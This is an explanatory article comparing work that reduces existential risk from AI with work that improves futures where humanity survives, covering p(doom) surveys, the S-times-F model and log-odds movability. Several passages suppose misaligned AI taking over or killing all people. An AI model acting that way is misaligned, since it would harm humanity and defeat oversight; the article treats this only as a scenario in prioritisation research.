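# Comparing AI risk strategies that matter only if humanity survives

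## The question and the terms

Work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has two broad aims. The first is to prevent an existential catastrophe, an event such as human extinction that permanently destroys almost all the value the future could have had. The second is to make the future better if no such catastrophe happens, for instance by keeping a small group from taking permanent control of an economy that runs on AI. This second kind of work matters only if humanity survives. How to weigh it against preventing catastrophe is disputed among philosophers, AI researchers and members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find where limited money and time do the most good.

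Suppose a researcher thinks humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. She can spend the next ten years on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Or she can study how people should share power and resources if advanced AI arrives and nothing goes irreversibly wrong, including who owns the output of an economy that needs few workers and what restrains a government that no longer needs soldiers. She can't choose between them from this estimate alone, because it leaves open how much of the 90% chance of catastrophe anyone could still prevent. The high risk seems to make planning the distribution of wealth a distraction. But if nobody can reduce that risk, alignment research achieves nothing, and she can only improve the futures in which humanity survives.

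### Survival, flourishing and p(doom)

Survival, or S, is the probability that no existential catastrophe happens this century. An existential catastrophe is defined by lost value, so people can outlive one. For example, a permanent dictatorship that wasted almost all of the future's potential value would be an existential catastrophe even if it kept humanity alive for a million years. Futures that avoid existential catastrophe are called surviving worlds, and they can still differ enormously in value. Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future given survival, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. An F of 50% means that surviving worlds are on average half as good as the best that humanity could achieve. If futures with an existential catastrophe are worth nothing, the expected value of the future is S times F.

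P(doom) is a person's probability of existential catastrophe from AI. It equals one minus S only if the person counts no other risks. The researcher with S at 10% has a p(doom) of 90% if she leaves out nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and somewhat lower if she includes them. In conversation people use p(doom) more loosely, for human extinction or for loss of control, over ten years or a century, so two people who quote the same number may expect quite different things.

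A marginal risk reduction is the small cut in the probability of existential catastrophe that comes from one more unit of effort, such as a year of work or a million dollars. Nobody can remove the whole 90% risk, so the researcher can only compare a cut from 90% to perhaps 89.999% with a trajectory change, which is a lasting change in how good the future is if humanity survives. Many proposals for trajectory change concern a lock-in, an event after which values, institutions or the distribution of power become close to permanent. A better distribution of power would be worth much less if the next generation could easily undo it.

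How much someone can reduce a risk depends on its movability, which is how much one unit of effort changes the probability of an outcome. A large risk can be less movable than a small one if nobody has a method that works on it. Some comparisons measure progress in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 10% chance of success means odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of about −2.2, and a 50% chance means log-odds of zero. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is an increase of about 0.70, while going from 50% to 51% is an increase of only about 0.04.

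### Improving a surviving world and betting on an unlikely one

The phrase "this only matters if we survive" fits two strategies that have little else in common. Work on sharing power and resources raises F but leaves the chance of survival roughly unchanged, so it relies on other people, or on luck, for humanity to survive.

A survival plan that rests on an unlikely assumption is an attempt to raise S. Suppose a group of campaigners prepares the technical details of a worldwide halt to AI training, which can happen only if the United States and China both want it within two years. If the chance of that is 3%, the plan can do nothing in the other 97% of cases, but in the 3% it might save everyone. An unlikely route to survival like this is an "out", the card players' word for a draw that would still win a losing game.

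People confuse the two because both help in only a minority of futures and both begin with the words "assume that". They differ in what happens if the assumption is true but nobody does the work. Humanity survives without the work on sharing power, though with a worse future, but it may not survive without the plan for a halt. The risks of error also differ. A researcher who is too optimistic about survival overrates her work on sharing power in proportion to her mistake, while campaigners who convince themselves of a false assumption may neglect another plan that would have worked.

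### Why some worlds drop out of the comparison

The researcher's choice is clearer if she sorts the possibilities by how hard the problem is. In the table below, values run from 0 (worthless) to 100 (the best feasible future). All the numbers are invented. A 1% chance that one career decides the fate of the world is far too high, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

| World | Probability | Value if she does alignment research | Value if she works on sharing power |
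|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed: catastrophe whatever she does | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| Close call: survival only if she does alignment research | 1% | 50 | 0 |
| Safe: survival whatever she does | 10% | 50 | 60 |
| Expected value | | 5.5 | 6.0 |

To compare two actions, she takes the difference between them in each world, multiplies it by the probability of that world, and adds up the results. The close call contributes 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 in favour of alignment research. The safe world contributes 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 in favour of sharing power. The doomed world contributes 0.89 × 0 = 0, and would contribute 0 at any other probability, so she can delete its row. If she then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, the close call gets 1/11 and the safe world 10/11. The expected values become 50 for alignment research and about 54.5 for sharing power, and the ranking does not change. This is a case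 of the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in the 1950s. Under this principle, a state of the world in which two options lead to the same result does not affect which option is better.

With these values, alignment research is the better choice whenever the close call is more than one fifth as likely as the safe world. This condition doesn't depend on her p(doom). Someone who puts the doomed world at 45%, the close call at 5% and the safe world at 50% is far more optimistic than she is but should reach the same verdict, because the ratio of close call to safe is still one to ten. The rule also applies to safe worlds. If she were choosing between two alignment projects that would leave the safe world equally good, she could ignore that world and compare the projects only in the close call.

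It is easy to misuse the rule by sorting worlds according to how they end. A world that ends in catastrophe is not necessarily doomed, because the close call also ends in catastrophe if she does no alignment research. If she looked only at the futures in which humanity survives, she would compare 50 with 60 and prefer sharing power, however many lives the alignment research might save. The categories have to be circumstances that her choice does not influence, such as the true difficulty of alignment. After deleting the doomed row, she still cannot assume that she lives in the safe world, because the close call keeps its one part in eleven.

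The larger condition is that the two actions make no difference in the doomed world. Suppose that alignment research, even where it fails, leaves AI systems with a little more regard for people, so that the future after a takeover is worth 1 point instead of 0. A future with 1% of the possible value is still an existential catastrophe by the definition above. But the extra point adds 0.89 × 1 = 0.89 to the score for alignment research, which is now 6.39 against 6.0, and the ranking reverses. Because the doomed world has 89% of the probability, a difference of one point there outweighs a difference of eight points in the safe world. It also matters if one of the two careers would make the years before a catastrophe much worse for her and her family. The advice to ignore the worlds where we are doomed is therefore sound only if she has checked that her choice makes no difference there.

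### Human extinction and the extinction of all intelligent life

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, held a public debate on the statement that extra effort does more good if it goes towards "reducing the chance of our extinction" than if it goes towards "increasing the value of futures where we survive" (*Existential Choices Debate Week*, 2025). Users voted by placing their avatars on a banner that ran from strong disagreement to strong agreement. *Best of*, the organisers' round-up, shows the final vote as a picture of that banner. Much of the argument during the week was about one word in the statement.

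The organisers used "our" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, because they thought most of the value in expected futures probably lies in worlds where digital minds flourish. They counted a future as extinction if it held no value, or next to none compared with other possible futures. They counted avoiding irreversibly bad futures, such as one under an immortal dictator, as improving the future rather than preventing extinction. They treated the two aims as mutually exclusive because otherwise someone who thinks preventing extinction is the best way to improve the future would have had to vote neutral.

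William MacAskill, a philosopher who took part in the week's symposium, replied that the definition would confuse people. Human extinction happens when the last member of the human lineage dies, and he counted descendant species and uploaded human minds as members. Total extinction happens when no Earth-originating intelligent life remains. An AI that killed every human being and built its own civilisation would cause human extinction but not total extinction. The definition covers only total extinction, so most work on AI safety and alignment, which aims to stop such an AI, falls under "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Someone who thinks stopping AI from killing everyone is the world's most urgent task could therefore consistently vote against extinction reduction.

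| Event | Human extinction | Total extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered pandemic kills all people and no comparable intelligence evolves again | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI kills all people and builds a civilisation of conscious AIs that wastes almost all of the future's value | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI kills all people and conscious AIs go on to live excellent lives | Yes | No | Depends on how much such lives count |
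| A permanent dictatorship wastes almost all of the future's value | No | No | Yes |

MacAskill suggested splitting the question into four activities: ensuring that Earth-originating intelligence has any future, making human-controlled futures more likely, making human-controlled futures better, and making AI-controlled futures better. He expected more interesting disagreement over the ranking of these four than over the vote. In his scheme, the researcher who faces a 10% chance of human survival is choosing between making human-controlled futures more likely and making them better, and total extinction has little bearing on that choice.

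The likelihood of total extinction depends on what AI successors are. One participant put it well below 1% this century, because it is hard to think of an AI catastrophe that the AIs themselves would not survive. Another, who expects superintelligent AI to wipe out the biosphere and doubts that the AI would count as life or matter morally, gave about 90% unless governments enforce a moratorium. The organisers leaned the same way on consciousness and wanted to count a world containing only unconscious machines as extinction. The two estimates therefore differ partly because the participants disagree about the nature of machine minds, and a better forecast of what AI will do to people would not resolve that disagreement.

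Other participants objected to splitting the two aims at all. Preventing an AI takeover may be the best way both to avoid extinction and to improve the futures in which people live, much as avoiding a serious car crash matters both because it could kill you and because it could ruin your life if you survived. This is a fair description of many real projects, but the researcher still has to choose between two careers that affect survival and flourishing in different proportions. One commenter on *Existential Choices Debate Week* also observed that people kept coming back to the practical question of what anyone could do to make the future better, if there is a future.

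The case for putting prevention first often starts from a principle that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named Maxipok: maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Bostrom considered it a rule of thumb at best, since there are other moral aims. Maxipok is most convincing if nearly all likely futures are either almost worthless or almost as good as possible, a claim called the dichotomy. The safe world in the researcher's table was worth 50 out of 100, which contradicts the dichotomy. If it had been worth 98, work on sharing power could have added at most 2 points.

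### Estimates of p(doom)

Published estimates don't separate doomed worlds from close calls, so even a perfectly accurate one would settle only part of the researcher's choice. They do show how unusual her 90% is. The older figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in ten from unaligned AI and one in six from all causes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-term geopolitical questions, how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, the median expert gave 12% and the median superforecaster 2%.

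The broadest recent sample comes from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* by AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The project collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the project removed people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or lasting loss of human power, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When the project pooled the 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

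A year earlier, in the 2023 round, the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2%, from 1,321 answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes that round's question, which asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Including disempowerment makes the question broader than extinction, but disempowerment is not the same as existential catastrophe, since some people can imagine a good future that humans no longer run. Researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so they are probably under-represented in the sample, and the answers were already more than 18 months old on publication. Still, a broad sample of authors is more informative than a self-selected crowd. The audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University answered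 an adapted version of the same question before the event began, and its mean was 50.5%.

The same AI Impacts respondents worried at least as much about surviving worlds as about lost ones. Portfolio reports that between 69% and 72% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern about authoritarian control of populations and growing inequality in the next thirty years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Concern depends on both how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be, so these answers cannot replace a comparison of S with F. But they suggest that many researchers would see value in both of her careers.

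The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent results, from an expert panel surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel answered a question about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. It did so for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

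| AI catastrophe by the end of | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100. Neither column is a p(doom), because a sudden disaster that killed one person in eight would meet the threshold even if humanity recovered completely, while a bloodless but permanent takeover by AI would not. Merging the columns into one number would require the probability of rapid progress, which an earlier question to the panel did not measure. As a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, pointed out, that question asked what share of the panellists will say in 2030 that AI most resembles the rapid scenario. The average expert's answer of 23% is therefore a forecast of other people's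 opinions. The 2026 round also covered who might hold power in a surviving world. With rapid progress, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

Some current and former employees of AI companies give higher probabilities for worse outcomes. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared human extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a chance of at least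 10%. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says safety teams are over-represented, so these are the views of well-informed individuals and don't show what the average employee thinks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who have warned about AI for many years, hold the position nearest to the researcher's 90%. Insider.gr's Greek edition of a Bloomberg article describes their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) as the most extreme form of the warning. They claim that if any company or government builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's, every human will die. A person who accepts this can still be hopeful about survival if she thinks governments will stop anyone from building it in time. In the table, she would move most close calls from alignment research to worlds where an international ban decides the outcome, and neither of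 the two careers on offer would be her first choice.

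## Multiplying the chance of survival by the value of what follows

Someone who has settled on a p(doom) still needs a way to weigh it against how good the future would be if humanity survives. William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell proposed one in August 2025, in the *Supplement* to the essay series *Better Futures* from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their model multiplies the chance of survival (S) by the value of the future if humanity survives (F, for flourishing), so an increase in either is worth more when the other is higher.

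### From expected value to S times F

MacAskill and Trammell split the expected value of an action into its effects before 2100 and afterwards. They drop the effects before 2100 because they accept longtermism, here the view that the best action must be close to the best for the long-term future. Someone who gives great weight to people alive today can't drop the earlier effects so easily, since preventing a catastrophe also saves those people. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, grants that special obligations to the present generation generally favour work on survival.

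The value after 2100 is an average over success and failure:

value = P(survival) × value given survival + P(failure) × value given failure

They measure value on a scale where total extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so an even better future could score above 1.

They then set the value given failure at zero. This is true by definition for extinction, but they also want to count as failures AI takeovers that waste nearly everything. So they treat the future as failed if something this century makes it almost certain that its value will be within 0.1 percentage points of zero. With S at 80% and F at 10%, surviving worlds contribute 0.08 and failed worlds at most 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002, which is small enough to ignore. With S at 1%, surviving worlds contribute 0.001 and failed worlds could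 contribute almost as much, so the approximation is much less reliable for someone with a p(doom) of 99%.

This cutoff also counts some disasters as survival. Suppose an AI takeover is 90% likely and would leave a future worth 1% of the best, while the other 10% of futures are worth 50% of the best. Most people would put S at 10%. Under the cutoff, S is 100%, F is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 5.9%, and preventing the takeover counts as work on flourishing. MacAskill concedes that the division can be unintuitive, but he and Trammell found no better one, and preventing takeovers that destroy essentially all value still counts as work on survival.

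The last step concerns later centuries. Humanity could get through this century and destroy itself in the next, so the authors split the remaining term again:

value ≈ P(survival this century) × P(survival later, given survival this century) × value given both

They assume that nothing we do now changes the chance of later survival, so that chance is the same for every action being compared. A 50% chance, for example, would halve every option's score without changing the ranking, so they divide it out. This leaves S × F, where F strictly means the value of a future in which humanity survives both periods. They admit that the assumption isn't quite true, but they expect that relaxing it would strengthen the case for flourishing, because work to make later centuries safer looks more like work on F than work on S.

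The model also requires F to be positive. If surviving worlds were on average worse than extinction, raising S would do harm. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, told readers in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* in April 2026 that the series leaves out futures of negative value only to keep the argument focused. He said neither he nor MacAskill thinks such futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring.

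### The example of 80% and 10%

MacAskill and Trammell illustrate the model with S at 80% and F at 10%, which makes the future worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8% of the best feasible future. Raising S by one percentage point gives 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081, a gain of 0.001. Raising F by one point gives 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088, a gain of 0.008, which is 8 times as large. This ratio equals S divided by F, because an increase in F is multiplied by S and an increase in S is multiplied by F.

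The paper's preferred comparison is between equal percentage cuts in the two problems. A 1% cut in the risk of catastrophe lowers it from 20% to 19.8%. That raises S to 80.2% and the value of the future to 0.0802, a gain of 0.0002. A 1% cut in the shortfall in flourishing, 1 − F, lowers it from 90% to 89.1%. That raises F to 10.9% and the value of the future to 0.0872, a gain of 0.0072, which is 36 times as large.

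The 36 has a simple general form. If r is the share of each problem that someone solves, the gain from survival is r × (1 − S) × F and the gain from flourishing is r × (1 − F) × S. Dividing the second expression by the first gives

[S ÷ (1 − S)] ÷ [F ÷ (1 − F)]

which is the odds of S divided by the odds of F, if we treat F as though it were a probability. An S of 80% has odds of 4, an F of 10% has odds of 1/9, and 4 divided by 1/9 is 36. Because r cancels out, the ratio is the same for solving 1% of each problem or all of it. In MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, the example appears in this complete form: removing all risk would gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future, and removing the whole shortfall in flourishing would gain 72%. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

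Forethought applies both measures to three other pairs of estimates, which the authors consider a reasonable range.

| S | F | Odds of S | Odds of F | One point of F, compared with one point of S | 1% of the shortfall, compared with 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.86 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 4 | 1/9 | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 1/19 | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 1/99 | 99 | 9,801 |

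The ratio of 9,801 comes from assuming that survival is nearly certain and that the future achieves only 1% of its potential. MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher end of the range and settle on a factor of about 100.

The ratio of 8 is relevant if a year of work would add as many points to F as to S, and the ratio of 36 if it would remove the same share of either problem. Both are assumptions about how progress works, and neither is based on data from actual projects. A third assumption, that equal effort brings equal progress in log-odds, would give yet another answer.

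### When survival is unlikely

The lowest S in Forethought's range is 65%, so anyone with a p(doom) above 35% falls outside it. The next table keeps F at 10% and lowers S. Gains are in percentage points of the value of the best feasible future.

| S | Gain from one point of S | Gain from one point of F | Ratio per point | Ratio per 1% of the problem | Removing all risk multiplies value by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
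| 80% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 36 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 100 |

One point of S is worth the same in every row, so a pessimist has no reason to value it more in absolute terms than an optimist does. But a point of F is worth less when S is lower, because a better future is worth little if it will probably never happen.

Both ratios equal 1 exactly when S equals F. Flourishing has the greater scale when S is higher than F, and survival does when S is lower. MacAskill states the first condition as our being closer to the ceiling on survival than to the ceiling on flourishing. This can be true even if the risk is large. If F is 10%, the argument from scale works for any risk below 90%, although it is much weaker at 85% than at 20%. If F is 5%, it works for any risk below 95%.

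The researcher from the earlier example puts S at 10%, and she valued the safe world at 50 out of 100, so her F is 50%. A point of S would be worth the same as a point of F if she put F at 10%, but at 50% it is worth five times as much, so scale favours survival. Work on sharing power still came out ahead because she assumed that it would add ten points to F, while alignment research would add only one point to S.

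The last column of the table shows the most that work on survival could multiply the value of the future. If S is 80%, removing all the risk takes S to 100%, which multiplies the value by 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. If S is 1%, it multiplies the value by 100. The limit for work on flourishing is 1 ÷ F, which is 10 in every row. So if p(doom) is 99%, work on flourishing can match work on survival in scale only if it could multiply the value of surviving worlds about a hundredfold, which is impossible unless F is 1% or less.

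These limits show which problem has more left to solve, and people with very different estimates of p(doom) can disagree about that even if they agree on everything else.

### How neglected each problem is

How much one more person could add depends on more than the scale of the problem. In many fields the first people take the best opportunities, so later arrivals achieve less. If each doubling of the workforce brings the same amount of progress, one more person in a field of 100 contributes as much to solving the problem as 100 more people in a field of 10,000. The effective altruism movement therefore usually compares problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability, which is how much of a problem a given increase in resources would solve.

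MacAskill and Trammell expect flourishing to be the more neglected problem and to remain so. Most people don't want to die and will pay to avoid it once they believe the danger is real. The US government values a statistical life, a measure of how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death, at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country is worth $10,000 to each inhabitant, and Forethought puts the national total at over $1 trillion. MacAskill and Trammell don't expect anyone to spend that much, but they expect some of this demand to turn into money and political attention as the risks become clearer.

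MacAskill and Trammell see much less demand for much of the work on flourishing than for work on survival. Few people care how a future civilisation will use resources outside the solar system, or whether a misaligned AI that kills us all will go on to create a slightly better future. Some problems are neglected even within popular causes. For example, many people work against autocracy, but very few study how to prevent a military coup that relies on AI. MacAskill and Trammell also see much less attention to flourishing than to survival among longtermists.

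This argument is weaker where poor futures would also hurt people alive today. MacAskill acknowledges in a note that many people strongly want to avoid authoritarian rule, whether from within the United States or from a rival that wins the race to advanced AI. He answers that we should compare the best opportunities within each cause, so it matters little that some areas of work on flourishing are crowded if others are still neglected. That is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend heavily on the neglected areas, which include some of the most speculative ones.

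Forethought estimates that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival in money and labour, adjusted for quality. It calls this "just a rough guesstimate" and gives no count of people or budgets to support it. It also guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel and leave the difference in scale. But if each guess could be anywhere in its range, the two together could multiply the scale ratio by anything from 0.1 to 10. The ratio of 36 in Forethought's example would then become anything from 3.6 to 360, which still favours flourishing. At the break-even point, where the scale ratio is 1, the guesses alone would decide which problem comes first.

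### How much depends on F

The surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe contain no estimate of F, and the result is very sensitive to it. The next table shows how much a 1% cut in the shortfall is worth compared with a 1% cut in the risk.

| F | Ratio if S is 80% | Ratio if S is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 396 | 11 |
| 10% | 36 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.01 |

Moving F from 1% to 90% changes the ratio by a factor of 891, while moving S from 50% to 95%, already a serious disagreement about doom, changes it by a factor of 19. According to Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill put F below 1% in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), raised it to nearly 10% after hearing some of the essay's arguments, and then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. With S at 80%, raising F from 1% to 10% cuts the ratio from 396 to 36.

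*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines value so that a future is worth 10% if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Many people would be horrified by the idea of taking that gamble over a peaceful and prosperous world. The paper acknowledges that its view isn't intuitively obvious and offers several arguments for it.

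The argument begins with a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and happy lives on a restored Earth or beyond it. Such a world could still contain an enormous moral mistake. Its inhabitants might own vast numbers of digital minds and treat them much worse than they could have. Or they might give digital minds the vote and so lose control of society, which would be a disaster if something about human values is especially important. And if value grows with the number of good lives, a civilisation that stays in one solar system achieves only a tiny fraction of the value it could, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

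To show how a single flaw could do so much damage, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as a product of separate factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Their toy model has five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected value of their product is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. The best feasible future, which they set at the 99.9th percentile, scores about 0.48. Dividing 0.03 by 0.48 gives an F of about 6.5%, which is within MacAskill's range. However, the same calculation gives about 26% with two factors and about 2% with ten, and nobody knows how many factors there are. The calculation also assumes that the factors are independent. If all five rose and fell together, perhaps because a well-governed world tends to do well on everything, F would be about 17%.

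Moorhouse and MacAskill argue more systematically by comparing moral theories. They call a theory "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and "easygoing" if many do. Theories on which value grows in proportion to resources are fussy, because a great future must use almost everything within reach in nearly the best way. Putting an upper limit on the value of the whole universe changes little, since humanity's share is probably too small for the limit to matter. A low limit on humanity's contribution is easier to approach. But if the theory adds up good and bad things separately, one star system's worth of misery in a universe of happiness is enough to keep the future below half of the best.

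They find only one kind of theory that is probably easygoing. It sets a low limit on the value of humanity's own contribution and subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. They consider it implausible, partly because a tiny change in the balance between good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one. But fussy theories have strange consequences too. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Anyone who finds this harder to accept than the flaws of the easygoing theory has reason to set F much higher than 10%.

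F need not be close to zero even if the target is narrow, because people may aim for it, as engineers aimed for powered flight. Forethought doubts that most people will come to share the correct moral view and act on it. People agree today on the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal, and that agreement could break down once technology lets everyone pursue their final goals directly. Forethought is more hopeful about trade. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants to fill the universe with as many happy lives as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. But groups might also threaten to create things that others find terrible, and carrying out even a few of these threats could cancel much of the gain. Trade also fails if a handful of people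 hold all the power and none of them cares about the right things.

A low F doesn't mean that surviving worlds would be bleak. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse pointed out that a future only a hundred-thousandth as valuable as the best one could still be wildly better than the world today, and all the joy and freedom in it would be real. This makes F hard to estimate by intuition, because people tend to judge a future by how good life in it would be and hardly at all by how much better it could have been.

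Uncertainty about morality makes the estimate harder still, because the ranking can reverse depending on how a researcher compares value across moral theories, even if her beliefs about AI and about each theory stay the same. Suppose the researcher with S at 10% thinks a fussy theory with an F of 1% and an easygoing theory with an F of 50% are equally likely to be correct. If she gives the best feasible future the same value on both theories, F averages 25.5%, and a 1% cut in the risk is worth about three times as much as a 1% cut in the shortfall. If she instead gives the average surviving future a value of 1 unit on both theories, the best feasible future is worth 100 units on the fussy theory and 2 on the easygoing one, or 51 on average. F is then 1/51, about 2%, and the cut in the shortfall is worth 5.6 times as much as the cut in the risk.

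Moorhouse and MacAskill object to making theories agree on the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future. In the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would have had to cut the weight of theories without an upper limit on value to less than a billionth of what it had been, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider absurd. The methods they find more plausible give such theories more influence, and so favour a low F. They call these comparisons "very thorny" and don't press any strong conclusion.

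## How much effort can change when the difficulty is unknown

Two people who agree on S and F can still disagree about where to work, because they may disagree about how much a year of work would change each one. The assumptions behind MacAskill and Trammell's ratios of 8 and 36 don't account for the difficulty of influencing an outcome that is already almost certain or almost impossible. The model in Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) does, by measuring the effect of work in log-odds. It also covers the common case where nobody knows how difficult the problem is.

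### From log-odds to probability

The log-odds of an outcome are the natural logarithm of its odds. They are zero at a 50% chance, about −2.2 at 10% and about +2.2 at 90%. A 99.99% chance has log-odds of about 9.2. The scale has no ends, so 100% is infinitely far from zero.

This formula turns log-odds, L, back into a probability, p:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L))

As L rises, p follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which is steepest at 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%. The next table shows the effect of adding 0.1 to the log-odds at five points on the curve.

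| Starting chance | Log-odds | Chance after adding 0.1 | Gain in percentage points | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | 1.10% | 0.10 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | −2.20 | 10.94% | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0 | 52.50% | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90.86% | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99.09% | 0.09 | 0.0099 |

Adding 0.1 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 1.105. At 1%, the odds are 1 to 99, so the probability rises by only about 0.1 percentage points. At 50%, the odds are 1 to 1, and the same addition raises the probability by about 2.5 points, about 25 times as much.

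The last column gives the slope of the curve. Since L = ln(p) − ln(1 − p), a small change dp in the probability changes the log-odds by dp/p + dp/(1 − p), which simplifies to dp ÷ [p(1 − p)]. Turned round, a small change in the log-odds changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. If one unit of effort adds α to the log-odds, then

movability = α × p(1 − p)

Forethought calls α the control parameter. It depends on how good the available methods are and how many people already use them, while p(1 − p) depends only on how likely the outcome is. Eliezer Yudkowsky has also proposed measuring contributions to survival in log-odds. The assumption that effort adds the same log-odds at every starting probability may not hold, but unlike an assumption of equal percentage-point gains, it never lets repeated effort raise a probability above 100%.

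### The hidden-difficulty model

Forethought introduces the problem with the example of a campaigner who wants a city council to pass a bill. In one version, the council members are undecided and will vote on their own judgement. In the other, the mayor has already taken a firm position and most members will follow, but the campaigner doesn't know which side the mayor is on. Lobbying looks much more useful in the first version, even though she gives the bill a 50% chance in both.

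While at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote about prioritising problems with unknown chances of success. He later had the idea of applying this to flourishing. Carlo Leonardo Attubato supplied the formal model and Fin Moorhouse wrote the text. They distinguish the objective chance of an outcome from a person's credences, which are her degrees of belief about what that chance is. The objective chance of survival can be pictured as the share of runs that would survive if our civilisation were run again many times with unnoticeably different starting conditions. The objective chance of flourishing is the share of those surviving runs that reach a mostly great future. F is a probability in this model, whereas for MacAskill and Trammell it was an average value. The two are the same if every surviving future is worth either everything or nothing.

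If the objective chance p is unknown, a person can average movability over her credences. Writing E for that average and m for the mean of p,

E[p(1 − p)] = E[p] − E[p²] = m − E[p²]

The variance of p, which measures how widely her credences are spread, equals E[p²] − m². So E[p²] is m² plus the variance, and

expected movability = α × [m(1 − m) − variance]

The mean, m, is the probability she would give if asked. For any given mean, uncertainty about the objective chance can only lower movability. If she is sure that the outcome is either impossible or guaranteed, the variance equals m(1 − m) and movability is zero.

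The newsletter edition of Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* starts with a 10% chance of flourishing, which could mean a real one-in-ten chance or near-certainty that humanity is either doomed or bound to succeed. If the objective chance is known to be 10%, movability is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times α. Suppose instead that someone has a 90% credence that the objective chance is 1% and a 10% credence that it is 91%. The mean is still 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10, but the variance is 0.9 × 0.09² + 0.1 × 0.81² = 0.0729. Subtracting the variance reduces expected movability to 0.09 − 0.0729 = 0.0171 times α, so the same effort does less than a fifth as much good.

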